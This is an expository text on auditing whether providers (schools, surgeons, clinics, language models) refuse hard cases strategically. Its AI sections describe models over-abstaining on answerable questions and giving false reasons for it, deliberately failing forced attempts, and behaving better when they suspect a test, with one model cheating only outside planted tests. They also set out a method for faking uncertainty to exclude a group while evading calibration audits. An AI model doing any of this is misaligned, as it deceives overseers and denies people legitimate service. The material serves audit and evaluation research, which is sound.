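The largest of these experiments concerns American schools. Charter schools are publicly funded but have more freedom than traditional public schools over money, staffing and teaching. If too many children apply, a charter school generally has to choose among them by lottery, so it can't pick the pupils who are easiest to teach. But it can discourage some parents from applying.

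Bergman and McFarlin (2020), in *Education for All?*, tested for this by sending emails from fictitious parents to charter schools and to traditional public schools that parents could choose. The basic email asked whether anyone could apply and how. Other versions added a randomly chosen sentence saying that the child had poor behaviour, bad grades, good grades and attendance, or an individualized education plan (IEP), a legal document that lists the services a disabled child must receive. Chalkbeat's *Want a charter school application?* (2018) quotes one version: "Her IEP says she has to be taught in a separate room."

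Schools answered 53% of the basic messages. The table gives the change in the response rate, in percentage points, when the email included the extra sentence.

| Message about the child | All schools | Charter schools | Traditional public schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a separate classroom | −5.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 |
| Poor behaviour | −7.0 | −7.6 | −5.3 |
| Bad grades | −2.4 | −1.5 | −4.4 |
| Good grades and attendance | +0.1 | −0.5 | +1.3 |

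The drop in replies is hard to defend as proper declining, even though nearly half the parents in the basic version also got no reply. A school without a suitable classroom might have a good reason to steer a disabled child elsewhere, but it would have to reply to do so, and a reply that explained this and named a better school would have counted as a response.

The charter schools look more like they were trying to avoid expense than to protect their test results. A school protecting its results has most reason to avoid children with bad grades, but charter schools answered those children's parents almost as often as usual, and the small difference could be chance. They answered much less often when a child would need a separate classroom. Educating a child with special needs costs on average 2.3 to 2.5 times as much as educating another child.

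Traditional public schools also encouraged some parents less than others. Trained coders read the replies and judged whether they encouraged the parent to apply. About 19.5% of the basic messages to traditional schools drew an encouraging reply. That rate fell by 6.5 percentage points for a child with bad grades and by 8.3 points for one with poor behaviour, but it did not fall for a child who needed a separate classroom.

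### Who pays for the separate classroom

Bergman and McFarlin also came close to varying difficulty and payoff separately, because American states fund special education in different ways. Some reimburse at least part of the cost of a pupil's services. Others give grants earmarked for special education, and many use a formula that adds to a school's general funds. If charter schools were avoiding expense, we would expect them to ignore fewer parents of special-education pupils in states that reimburse costs.

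| How the state funds special education | Change in charter schools' response rate when the child needs a separate classroom |
|---|---|
| Formula | −8.0 points |
| Earmarked grants | −5.8 points |
| Reimbursement of costs | −1.2 points |

The difference in differences between reimbursement and formula funding is −1.2 − (−8.0), or 6.8 points. Charter schools showed little of this reluctance where the state reimbursed costs. J-PAL's *Auditing Schools' Responsiveness to Students with Disabilities in Districts of Choice* concludes that reimbursement may remove the incentive to discourage these applications.

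The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. Bergman and McFarlin randomized the messages but not the states' funding systems, so states that reimburse costs, such as Wisconsin and Michigan, may also differ from the others in how they supervise charter schools or treat disability. The result is barely statistically significant, and Bergman and McFarlin call it suggestive. An earlier account of the research, Disability Scoop's *‘Mystery Shopper’ Experiment Finds Charters Often Snub Those With Special Needs*, contradicts it, reporting that higher reimbursement did not affect whether charter schools replied.

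A second comparison gives the cost explanation little support. Some charter schools are legally their own school district and must provide a disabled pupil's services alone, while others belong to a larger district that can share the expense. If cost were the reason, the schools that are their own district should have been noticeably less responsive. The difference was 0.8 points, which is well within the range expected by chance.

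Charter schools' reluctance toward children with special needs is well established, since it appeared in both rounds of the experiment, in 2014 and 2018. Expense is the most plausible reason, but the experiment randomly varied only the child's characteristics, so the randomization can't separate expense from other reasons.

### The experiment still to be done

None of these studies varied difficulty and a score separately in otherwise identical cases.

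| Study | Difficulty | Income | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burack | High in both groups | Not controlled | Varied, but together with the operation |
| Bisgaier and Rhodes, specialist clinics | Constant within each pair | Varied | Not varied |
| Rhodes and Bisgaier, dentists | Constant | Varied, including within a single call | Not varied |
| Toronto family doctors | Varied at random | Unknown for each doctor | Not varied |
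| Marshall and colleagues | Varied | Not varied | Not varied |
| Bergman and McFarlin | Varied at random | Differed between states, not at random | Not varied |

The evidence that income affects acceptance is therefore much better than the evidence from planted cases that scores affect it. The best evidence on scores still comes from changes in real reporting rules and from what surgeons say about themselves.

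The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to design. An investigator could write matched pairs of patient files, with a sentence added to one file in each pair to tell surgeons that the register excludes that patient. Every file would involve the same operation, to keep the consequences of refusal the same. Half the pairs would describe easy patients and half hard ones. Surgeons would say whether they would operate and, if not, what they would do for the patient instead. Their answers might differ from their decisions in a clinic, but the comparison wouldn't mix different operations, such as bypasses and repairs of torn aortas.

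The follow-up question matters because two different groups of surgeons could produce the same 33 points. If those who decline the counted patient name a more experienced colleague, the score may be prompting referrals they should have been making anyway. But surgeons who name nobody, and would have operated had the patient not counted, can't believably claim that they lacked the skill or were concerned for the patient.

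## Testing whether the refuser could have handled the case

Planted files could show that surgeons refuse more hard patients when the results count, but not whether those surgeons would have operated successfully. In a forced attempt, an investigator tests this directly by making the refuser try a case it declined and checking the result.

When a language model declines a question, a researcher can remove the option to abstain and ask the same question again. This takes little effort and harms nobody, whereas no hospital would make a surgeon perform an operation that the surgeon considers too difficult.

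### Adding and removing "Unknown"

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 1,000 logic questions. Each question listed some statements and asked whether a conclusion was true or false. All the questions had an answer. The researchers posed each question twice, once with only "True" and "False" as options and once with "Unknown" added.

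When "Unknown" was offered as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points, from about 79% to 60%. GPT-5.4-nano changed the most. On the harder of the two question sets, it chose "Unknown" for 69.4% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2%.

Ling and colleagues then repeated the questions that the models had answered "Unknown", without offering that option. The models got about 66% of them right.

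The models chose the third option almost as often when it was "Triangular" or "Cerulean" as when it was "Unknown", and one wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. But adding "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science and medicine had little effect, and no model chose it for more than 7.4% of the questions in any set. In a family of open models, the effect came mainly from training the models to follow instructions, and it was weaker in the larger versions.

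Ling and colleagues conclude that abstention can be a habit triggered by an extra option. Some of these abstentions may instead be plain mistakes. Both sets of logic questions normally include items whose correct answer is "Unknown" because the statements don't settle the matter, though the main test left those items out. A model that fails to find a proof may wrongly conclude that none exists. This would explain why questions that needed longer proofs got more "Unknown" answers. It can't explain all the abstentions, because in 40.6% of them the model's written reasoning had already reached the right conclusion, according to a separate program that read it.

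### What a 66% success rate means

Guessing gets half of true/false questions right. A model that knew the answers to about a third of the declined questions and guessed the rest would get 66% right, so the result doesn't show that the models could solve most of them.

The questions the models declined were also clearly harder for them. When "Unknown" was available, they answered 65.5% of the questions and got 59.5% of the whole set right, so about 91% of their answers were correct.

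Whether the models should have answered depends on λ, the number of points a mistake loses when a right answer gains one. With a 66% chance of being right, answering is better than declining if λ is below about 1.9. If λ is 1, each answer gains 0.32 points on average. If λ is 3, as in a clinic where a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, each answer loses 0.36 points on average, so declining all of these questions would be better than answering them all. Ling and colleagues measured plain accuracy, which has no penalty for mistakes, so by that measure the models should always have answered.

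Answering some of them might be even better. An average of 66% could mean that the model has a 66% chance on every question, so it should decline them all when λ is 3. It could also mean that the model knows a third of the answers and has a 50% chance on the rest, so it should answer only that third. A forced attempt gives one right or wrong answer per question, so the researcher can't tell these two situations apart without also knowing how confident the model was.

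### Refusals that forced attempts support

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), one model writes programs and another looks for bugs in them. After training, the programming model declined many tasks. To test those refusals, Agarwal and colleagues blocked the opening words of its abstention message, so it had to write a program every time. It failed 86% of the tasks it had declined, compared with 58% of all tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, it failed 99% of the declined tasks and 85% of all tasks.

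The failure rate on declined tasks is informative only when compared with the rate on all tasks, because a high rate alone could just mean that the test was hard. If the model had declined tasks at random, the two rates would have been about equal. They would also be equal for a model that declined everything, as another model in the study did on all 400 LiveCodeBench problems.

The failure rates on declined and attempted tasks differ by more than the 86% and 58% figures suggest, because the 58% covers all tasks, including the declined ones. In normal use, the model wrote wrong programs for 28.6% of the same validation tasks. Together, these figures imply that it declined roughly a third of the tasks and failed about 43% of those it attempted.

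Park and colleagues did a similar test on the question-answering system they had trained to abstain when its documents were insufficient. In the version built on Qwen3-8B, 10.9% of the forced answers were right, compared with 53.8% of the answers it gave by choice.

| Declined cases | Success when forced | Comparison | Answering pays if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues, logic questions | about 66% | about 91% of questions answered by choice | 1.9 |
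| Agarwal and colleagues, validation tasks | 14% | 42% of all tasks | 0.16 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, LiveCodeBench | 1% | 15% of all tasks | 0.01 |
| Park and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 10.9% | 53.8% of questions answered by choice | 0.12 |

The last column treats declining as worth nothing and every mistake as equally bad, but a mistake is less bad if a second model catches it. Agarwal and colleagues score a right program as 1, an unnoticed wrong one as −1, a wrong one that the second model catches as 0.5, and declining as 0.1. On that scale, a program with a 14% chance of being right would be worth attempting if the second model caught at least 64% of wrong programs and raised no false alarms.

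### Good answers among the refusals

A low success rate on forced attempts doesn't justify every refusal either. In Moon's study of stated thresholds, OLMo 3 was told to answer only if it was at least 50% likely to be right, and it declined 483 of 500 questions. When it had to answer those 483, it got 32% right. That is below the threshold, so the refusals look reasonable.

Moon also asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its forced answer was correct, and used questions with known answers to convert its reply into a realistic probability. If the models had given only the answers with a probability above 50%, they would have answered 46% of the questions, on average across the 12 model versions, and 71% of those answers were right. When allowed to decline, the models answered only 7%. Under the stated rule, they should therefore have answered many of the questions they declined.

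The conversion worked well partly because Moon fitted it to questions from the same sets. When Moon fitted it to one set and applied it to another with more obscure questions, the advantage disappeared.

### Whether confidence decides what a model declines

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, first required GPT-4o to answer 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They measured its confidence from the probability it gave to the option it chose. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and changed the instructions to urge caution and warn, falsely, that some questions might have no correct answer.

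GPT-4o got 63.7% right in the first round. In the second, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its first-round confidence predicted which questions it would abstain on far better than their difficulty or wording did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, as if a wrong answer lost a little over three times as many points as a right answer gained.

But the threshold was loose. If GPT-4o had answered only when its confidence was above 77%, at least 77% of its answers should have been right, but only 69.1% were. Assuming it would have done equally well on the answered questions in both rounds, it would have got about 60% of the declined ones right.

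Kumaran and colleagues also changed the confidence of Gemma 3 27B directly. They identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguished confident answers from hesitant ones, and added or subtracted it while the model ran. The model's abstention rate fell from 66.5% at the lowest confidence setting to 7.0% at the highest, while its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. These figures imply that it got about half of the extra questions right, twice the rate expected from guessing among four options. This is also a kind of forced attempt, though the change may have affected the answers themselves too.

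These results are compatible with those of Ling and colleagues. The wording of the request seems to strongly affect how many questions a model declines, while confidence affects which ones. Wording can even override an instructed threshold. Moon notes that when Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer if it was more than 10% confident, it still abstained on 47% of the questions, although a blind guess would have had a 25% chance of being right. Moon also trained a model to abstain. It answered 1% of questions at a threshold of 75%, but over 93% once the prompt included a line asking for a short reply.

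### The reasons models give

Asking a model why it declined would be much simpler, but its explanation can be false. Ling and colleagues tried this with questions that all had answers, after their models had chosen "Unknown". They offered two explanations: the model wasn't capable of answering, or the question had no answer. The models chose the second, false explanation in 94.6% to 100% of cases.

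The models could choose only between those two explanations, and neither explanation mentioned the extra option. Still, a model that calls a question faulty when it has merely failed to solve it gives an investigator bad information. Ling and colleagues suggest that training may cause this confusion, because the training examples end in the same words whether the declined question is unanswerable or just difficult.

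Stated confidence is somewhat more useful, but it tends to be too high. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models attempt 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves on several scales from 1 to 10. Ratings of effort or ability usually predicted failure better than ratings of confidence, and the effort ratings were also less optimistic. An investigator might therefore do better to ask a model how hard it found a task than how sure it is. Bhattacharyya and colleagues treat these ratings only as predictors and take no position on whether a model can observe its own workings.

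### How a lender could fake uncertainty

An institution may have a reason to tamper with its model's confidence. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) imagine a lender that wants to avoid a certain group of applicants. Rejecting them outright might attract a regulator's attention, so the lender alters its model to have low confidence in its predictions about them. The model then abstains, which looks like caution to an outsider, but the applicants face a long manual review that many will give up on.

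Rabanser and colleagues show that such tampering is easy. They continue training an ordinary classifier, which gives a probability to each possible answer. For people outside the targeted group, training rewards the right answer as usual. For people inside it, training pushes the probabilities towards an almost even spread that slightly favours the right answer. If there are C possible answers and ε is the size of the advantage, the target probabilities are

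right answer: ε + (1 − ε)/C

each wrong answer: (1 − ε)/C

In one experiment, the model sorted pictures into 20 categories with ε set to 0.15, so the target probability was about 19% for the right category and about 4% for each wrong one. The model would still choose the right category, but with so little confidence that almost any threshold would make it abstain.

Accuracy checks don't catch this, because the answers stay right, but making the model attempt cases from the targeted group would reveal it. This takes no special technique with a classifier, which computes its best guess even when it declines to answer. An auditor who doesn't know which group to suspect can collect these guesses for a large set of test cases and compare the model's confidence with how often it is right.

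### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. An auditor sorts the test cases into bins by confidence, for instance 50–60% and 60–70%. For each bin, the auditor takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

sum over bins of (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

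Suppose a lender's model assesses 1,000 applicants. For 950 of them, it is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. The other 50 belong to the targeted group, and for them the model is only 60% confident but still right 90% of the time. Its confidence matches its accuracy for the 950 and is 30 percentage points too low for the 50, so the calibration error is 0.05 × 0.30, or 0.015.

That figure is low. Rabanser and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.03 as an example of what an auditor might tolerate, since no real model is perfectly calibrated. Their audit therefore checks every bin separately and fails the model if any gap is too large. This would reveal the 30-point gap in this example.

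They tried the attack on several datasets, including these four. Before the attack, they calibrated each model by a standard method.

| Test data | Targeted group | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before and after | Gap in the targeted bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, pictures of objects | Willow trees | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.066, 0.182 | 58 points |
| UTKFace, ages from photographs | White men | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 33 points |
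| Credit, loan repayment | Under-35s with low credit scores who want home-improvement loans | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 11 points |
| Adult, income above $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 9 points |

In the most striking result, the model's accuracy stayed at about 84% overall and 92% on willows, but its calibration error nearly tripled.

But the willows can't account for most of that increase. The calibration error rose by 0.116, and the willows made up only 1% of the test pictures. Changing the confidence of 1% of cases can raise the error by at most 0.02, so the extra training must have changed the model's confidence in many other pictures. Rabanser and colleagues observed that cases just outside a targeted group tend to lose some confidence too. A more precise attack would raise the overall calibration error less, which is another reason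 to check each bin.

A limit of 0.03 on the overall error would also have given the wrong result for all four datasets. The altered loan and income models would have passed, while both image models would have failed before anyone tampered with them. Rabanser and colleagues do advise looser limits for complex data such as images. An auditor would need to know what error an unaltered model of the same kind usually has.

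### Proving the result without revealing the model

A dishonest lender could show the auditor a different model, or invent the confidence figures. An honest lender might refuse to hand over its model because it is a trade secret. Rabanser and colleagues address both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The audit works as follows:

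1. The lender commits to its model. This is like putting it in a sealed envelope, because the auditor can't see inside and the lender can't change the contents later.
2. The auditor supplies test cases with known answers.
3. The lender runs the model on each case and proves that the output came from the committed model.
4. The lender sorts the outputs into confidence bins and proves that it has added up the confidence and the right answers correctly.
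5. The auditor learns only whether every bin is within the agreed limit.

Step 3 alone would not be enough. Rabanser and colleagues prove that someone can build false uncertainty about a chosen group into a network without changing its other outputs. A lender that did this could truthfully prove that its model produced the low confidence.

The proof is practical for small models but slow for large ones. On a laptop, it took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model, or about an hour for all 9,000 test cases. The estimate for the face model was 333 seconds per picture, or about 18 days for its 4,741 test pictures.

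### What a calibration audit can miss

The test data must include the targeted group. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of that group from the data, the attack became much harder to detect. An auditor who doesn't know which group the lender wants to avoid needs broad data, with enough people from even small groups.

A targeted group can also go unnoticed when it is mixed with cases that are genuinely uncertain. Suppose the 50 targeted applicants share their bin with 450 others for whom the model is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Of the 500, the model is right about 315, or 63%. The gap in the bin shrinks from 30 points to 3, though it is still 30 points for the 50. Calculating the gap for each group separately would reveal the problem, but only if the auditor thought to check that group.

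The attacker can also use a milder attack, which is harder to detect but less precise in which cases it excludes. With ε at 0.8 instead of 0.15, the willow model's calibration error was 0.068, almost the same as before any tampering, although the targeted bin still had a gap of 12 points. But the target confidence for willows was about 81%, so a threshold high enough to exclude them would also exclude many other pictures.

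Failing the audit doesn't prove dishonesty. A model can become badly calibrated by accident, for example when the people it assesses change over time. A bin with few cases can also fail by chance. Among 20 cases with a true success rate of 60%, the observed rate will often be off by ten percentage points or more. Rabanser and colleagues say that a failed audit should lead to further investigation and is not by itself evidence of tampering.

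Passing doesn't prove good judgement either. A model that reports 80% confidence in every case and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which cases to decline. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, explains that calibration alone can't correct a model that ranks its cases badly. The audit is also valid only if abstention depends on confidence. A lender that declines people for some other reason can still report accurate confidence figures, so the auditor must also check that the declined cases were the ones below the threshold.

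### Failing the test on purpose

A forced attempt can mislead if the refuser doesn't really try. Someone who declined a case by claiming to lack the skill has a reason to fail at it, because success would show that the claim was false.

An experiment in *Confidential Guardian* shows how this could work in a model. When Rabanser and colleagues set ε to zero, the right answer lost its small advantage, and the model's accuracy on willows fell from 92% to 6%, about what guessing among 20 categories would give. The overall calibration error was 0.070, close to the original 0.066, because the model's low confidence now matched its low accuracy. If forced to classify willows, this model would fail and look well calibrated, as if it couldn't recognise them.

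Rabanser and colleagues point out that checks on accuracy would easily catch this. But the check would have to measure accuracy on willows separately, since overall accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. It would also need a baseline, because an accuracy of 6% is suspicious only when compared with the 92% the same network got before the tampering.

A model can also fail a forced attempt unintentionally. If it stops attempting hard cases during training, as the search agent that refused everything did, it gets no more practice at them. The failures that Agarwal and colleagues found might partly reflect such a loss of skill. However, the trained model failed 85% of all LiveCodeBench tasks when forced to try, about the same as the original model before training, which is some evidence against this explanation. A researcher could settle the question by giving the original model only the tasks that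 the trained one declined.

When the refuser is a person, an investigator can make deliberate failure harder by mixing the declined cases with accepted ones and requiring the refuser to attempt them all. The refuser then has to remember which ones to fail. Paying for success also helps. The dentists who refused a publicly insured boy but then found him an appointment for cash had little reason to pretend they couldn't treat him.

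### Following the patients a surgeon declined

An investigator who can't make a surgeon operate on declined patients can check how those patients did when other surgeons operated on them. Suppose a surgeon declines 30 patients, and colleagues with similar results on routine patients operate on 20 of them. If three of the 20 die, the 15% mortality rate suggests that the surgeon could have operated on many of these patients with reasonable results.

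This comparison has several weaknesses. The colleagues may have chosen the healthiest 20 of the 30, in which case the rate is weak evidence about the ten whom nobody treated. Some patients may have become sicker while looking for another surgeon, which would make the operation look more dangerous than it would have been at first. The colleagues may also be better at difficult cases, even if their routine results match the refuser's.

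A hospital rota can remove some of these problems. Suppose two surgeons take emergency patients in alternate weeks, so that neither chooses who arrives and their patients are alike on average. One operates on 90% of the patients and the other on 70%. Among all the patients who arrive, treated or not, 6% die in the first surgeon's weeks and 8% in the second's. If the surgeons are equally skilled and give the same care otherwise, the difference must come from the 20% of patients on whom only the first would operate. The benefit of surgery for those patients is then

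(8% − 6%) / (90% − 70%) = 10 percentage points

so operating on ten of them would save one life on average. The more cautious surgeon's refusals therefore cost lives, whatever the reason for them.

The calculation depends heavily on the two surgeons being equally skilled. If the second surgeon also loses more of the patients whom both would accept, refusals don't explain all of the two-point difference. An investigator can check this by comparing the surgeons' results with routine patients, though this may not reveal a difference in skill at hard operations. The rota also has to cover thousands of patients, because a difference between 6% and 8% could easily be chance in a few hundred.

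Checking a surgeon's own earlier results avoids the problem of comparing two people. A surgeon who operated successfully on forty similar patients in the years before the state began publishing death rates can't easily claim never to have had the skill. Those results are also hard to fake, because the surgeon had no reason at the time to operate badly. But skill fades without practice, so a surgeon who has declined such patients for five years may now be right to do so.

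## How much planted refusals can prove

Following a surgeon's declined patients can take years, and comparing two surgeons on a rota requires thousands of patients. Planted cases are quicker, so an auditor may hope to judge a single provider with about twenty of them. Whether that is enough depends mainly on how often an honest provider would refuse the same cases.

### From refusals to odds

Suppose an auditor plants hard cases that are within a clinic's competence. Suppose also that an honest clinic would decline 15% of them, perhaps because it was busy or had a reasonable doubt about one patient, and a cream-skimming clinic would decline 60%. The cream-skimmer is then four times as likely as the honest clinic to decline a planted case, so a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.15, or 4. The ratio for an acceptance is 0.40/0.85, or about 0.47, which favours honesty.

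If the clinic decides each case separately, the auditor can multiply the ratios. Nine refusals and eleven acceptances give

(0.60/0.15)⁹ × (0.40/0.85)¹¹ ≈ 66

so the results favour cream-skimming by about 66 to 1. Small changes in the count matter a lot. Eight refusals in twenty would favour cream-skimming by only 8 to 1, and seven would be close to even.

The probability that the clinic is cream-skimming also depends on the prior, which is how likely the auditor thought it was before the test, so a likelihood ratio of 66 to 1 doesn't by itself make skimming almost certain. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. If one clinic in ten skims, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and nine refusals raise them to about 7 to 1, or 88%.

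| Chance of cream-skimming before the test | After one refusal | After nine refusals in twenty | After nine in twenty, if an honest clinic would decline 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 99% | 31% |
| 10% | 31% | 88% | 5% |
| 1% | 4% | 40% | 0.4% |

The last column shows what happens if the auditor has overrated the clinic's competence. If an honest clinic with the same staff and equipment would decline 40% of these cases, nine refusals in twenty are 2.25 times as likely from an honest clinic as from a cream-skimming one. If the auditor accused every clinic that refused nine or more, about one honest clinic in 750 would be wrongly accused if the assumed 15% refusal rate is right, but two in five if the true rate is 40%.

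Even slight doubt about the honest rate greatly weakens the evidence. If there is a one in ten chance that the rate is 40% instead of 15%, the ratio for nine refusals falls from 66 to about 4, the same ratio that a single refusal seemed to give at the start. Planting more cases doesn't necessarily help. Eighteen refusals in forty cases would lower the ratio to about 2, because a refusal rate of 45% is closer to 40% than to 60%.

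The multiplication also fails if the decisions aren't independent. If all nine refusals came in a fortnight when the clinic had closed its list, they provide little more evidence than one refusal would. The ratio also compares only the two explanations the auditor chose. A clinic that turns people away out of prejudice might also refuse 60%, so the auditor also needs the easy and uncounted versions of each case.

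### Answers on paper

The cheapest planted case is a vignette, a written description of a patient followed by a question about what the doctor would do. *Analysis of referral behaviour* (Morrell and Roland, 1990) tested whether such answers match what doctors really do. Twenty British GPs read short descriptions of 21 invented patients and decided whether to refer each one to hospital. If they decided against referral, they tore off a strip of coloured paper to see what happened next, for up to six steps. GPs who referred early got high scores.

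The GPs' scores hardly predicted their real referral rates, which varied fourfold, even though many GPs commented that the cases seemed realistic. The correlation was 0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The scores weren't very stable either. When 19 of the GPs repeated the exercise a year later, some scores had moved by as much as 12 points, half the whole group's original range of 24 to 48.

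With only twenty doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation ran from −0.33 to 0.67. A fairly strong relationship is still possible, though Morrell and Roland thought it very unlikely. Real referral rates are also an imperfect measure, since they depend on which patients come in. Moore and Roland (1989), in *How much variation in referral rates among general practitioners*, showed that much of the variation in earlier studies may have been chance, because most counted fairly few referrals.

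Researchers disagree about how well vignettes measure what doctors do. *Testing the effectiveness of an innovative information package on practitioner reported behaviour* cites a large study that found them valid for this purpose and more accurate than patients' notes. *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* cites growing evidence that doctors do less for real patients than they say they would, and concludes that vignettes measure knowledge better than practice. Morrell and Roland suggest that vignettes work best for narrow questions, such as whether to prescribe for an ear infection. A referral decision is less narrow, because it also depends on local services and pressure from the patient.

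Accepting a hard case is more like a referral in this respect. A surgeon who agrees on paper to operate doesn't risk a higher death rate either, so the matched files proposed earlier for heart surgeons would probably understate cream-skimming.

### Who answers the phone

Planted callers get a real decision, but often not from a clinician. Receptionists answered most of the Toronto calls, and the callers spoke to triagists in *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, a study of Dutch out-of-hours centres. A receptionist who turns away a diabetic may be following the doctor's instructions, applying a rule about full patient lists or acting on a personal dislike.

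A planted call is poor evidence of a doctor's motive, because the doctor may never have heard of the patient. That hardly matters to the diabetic who is turned away, and an auditor can fairly hold the practice responsible. A referral letter addressed to the doctor would be better evidence of motive, though the auditor would need another doctor willing to send it.

### Patients who give themselves away

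A provider who recognises a planted patient may behave better than usual, but published detection rates are low. The systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* gives a detection rate of 3%, based on the three reports that stated one. At that rate, detection makes little difference to the results. If a clinic refuses 60% of hard cases but accepts every patient it recognises as planted, a 3% detection rate lowers its measured refusal rate to 58%. A 30% detection rate would lower it to 42%.

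These rates may be too low, because they often count only the suspicions that providers mention. *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, a Chinese study, reported a detection rate of zero because no doctor voiced any suspicion, but a doctor who suspects a patient may have no reason to say so. For *Using the Simulated Patient Methodology to Assess Paracetamol-Related Counselling for Headache*, researchers gave pharmacies a form for reporting suspected visits, so that the researchers could exclude them. That is better, but staff may report real customers too. An auditor could test how well staff guess by asking them to pick out the actors from a list of recent patients, real and planted.

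### Models that suspect a test

Language models suspect tests much more often than doctors seem to. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was facing an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute. Models don't always mention their suspicions. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in the institute's tests, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

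A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three other recent models (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little idea of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

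The blogger peralice (2026) tried to measure the effect directly in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that tempted models to cheat and adding one line that said it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites contrary evidence from Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they suspected a test. Fable 5.1's small change fits that finding, so the effect may be new.

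None of this work measured abstention, and it is hard to guess whether a model that suspects a test would abstain more or less. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that models may behave well because someone is testing them, or badly because they believe that actions in a simulation have no consequences. A model that takes a planted question for a test of honesty might say "I don't know" more often than usual, while one that takes it for an exam might guess. An auditor could use peralice's method here, asking the same questions with and without a line announcing a test and comparing the abstention rates.

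Researchers can also interfere with a model's suspicion that it is being tested, which they can't do with a doctor. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content in one of its 2025 models. In some cases, the model then misbehaved more often.

Evaluators disagree about how much a test can show once the model has recognised it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw nothing egregious in Opus 4.6. But according to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the model voiced so much suspicion that it was being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend that evaluators still treat bad behaviour as important evidence,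 even if the model reasoned that its surroundings were simulated. They found that the model's reasons for thinking so were often invalid.

The two positions are compatible because Apollo was doubting good behaviour, while Järviniemi and colleagues were assessing bad behaviour. Similarly, if a clinic accepts a patient it knows to be an actor, the auditor learns almost nothing about how the clinic treats real patients, but a refusal would still need explaining.

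### Healthy actors and hard cases

Simulated patients usually have to be healthy, so that nothing a doctor finds contradicts the script. For *Irrational Use of Medicine in the Treatment of Presumptive Asthma*, researchers in rural China trained five women of about 25 and had a hospital examine them first to make sure they had no confusing symptoms. A healthy young woman can describe asthma convincingly, but she can't pass for an 80-year-old with failing kidneys, and a blood test would show that her kidneys are healthy.

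So the patients a cream-skimmer most wants to avoid are the hardest to plant in person. A phone call avoids this problem but, as in Toronto, can't show whether a clinic later turns the patient down at a screening visit.

Actors also have to protect themselves from unnecessary treatment. In *The effect of a mystery shopper scheme on prescribing behavior*, they had orders to refuse every test and treatment except a temperature check and a throat examination. A real patient who did this would seem difficult, and a doctor might decline them for that reason alone.

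Differences between actors can also mislead the auditor. *Using the Simulated Patient Method to Evaluate the Community Pharmacy Management* reviewed eight studies and found none that clearly explained how the researchers had limited such differences. If a polite actor plays the easy patients and a brusque one plays the hard patients, the auditor may mistake a dislike of rudeness for cream-skimming. The same actor should therefore present both cases in a matched pair.

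### Accepting whatever looks planted

A provider who faces planted cases every year can learn to spot them. The callers may have no medical history on file, or may all ask the same questions in the same order. Suppose the cream-skimming clinic learns to recognise half of the planted cases and accepts those, but still refuses 60% of all other hard cases. Its measured refusal rate falls to 30%, or six refusals in twenty planted cases. That result favours honesty by about 9 to 1, even though the clinic refuses real patients as often as before.

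Something similar may have happened with Fable 5.2. In almost every one of a set of planted tests built to tempt models into cheating, peralice found that it cheated at a rate close to zero. The model then cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have flaws in its scoring. One task is weak evidence, but auditors should look for this kind of gap between planted tests and ordinary tasks.

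An auditor can check a clinic's referral records for signs that it recognises planted patients. If the clinic accepts 70% of planted patients but only 40% of real patients whom experts rate as equally hard, either it recognises the actors or the planted cases are easier than intended. Using new scripts for each round would make the actors harder to recognise.

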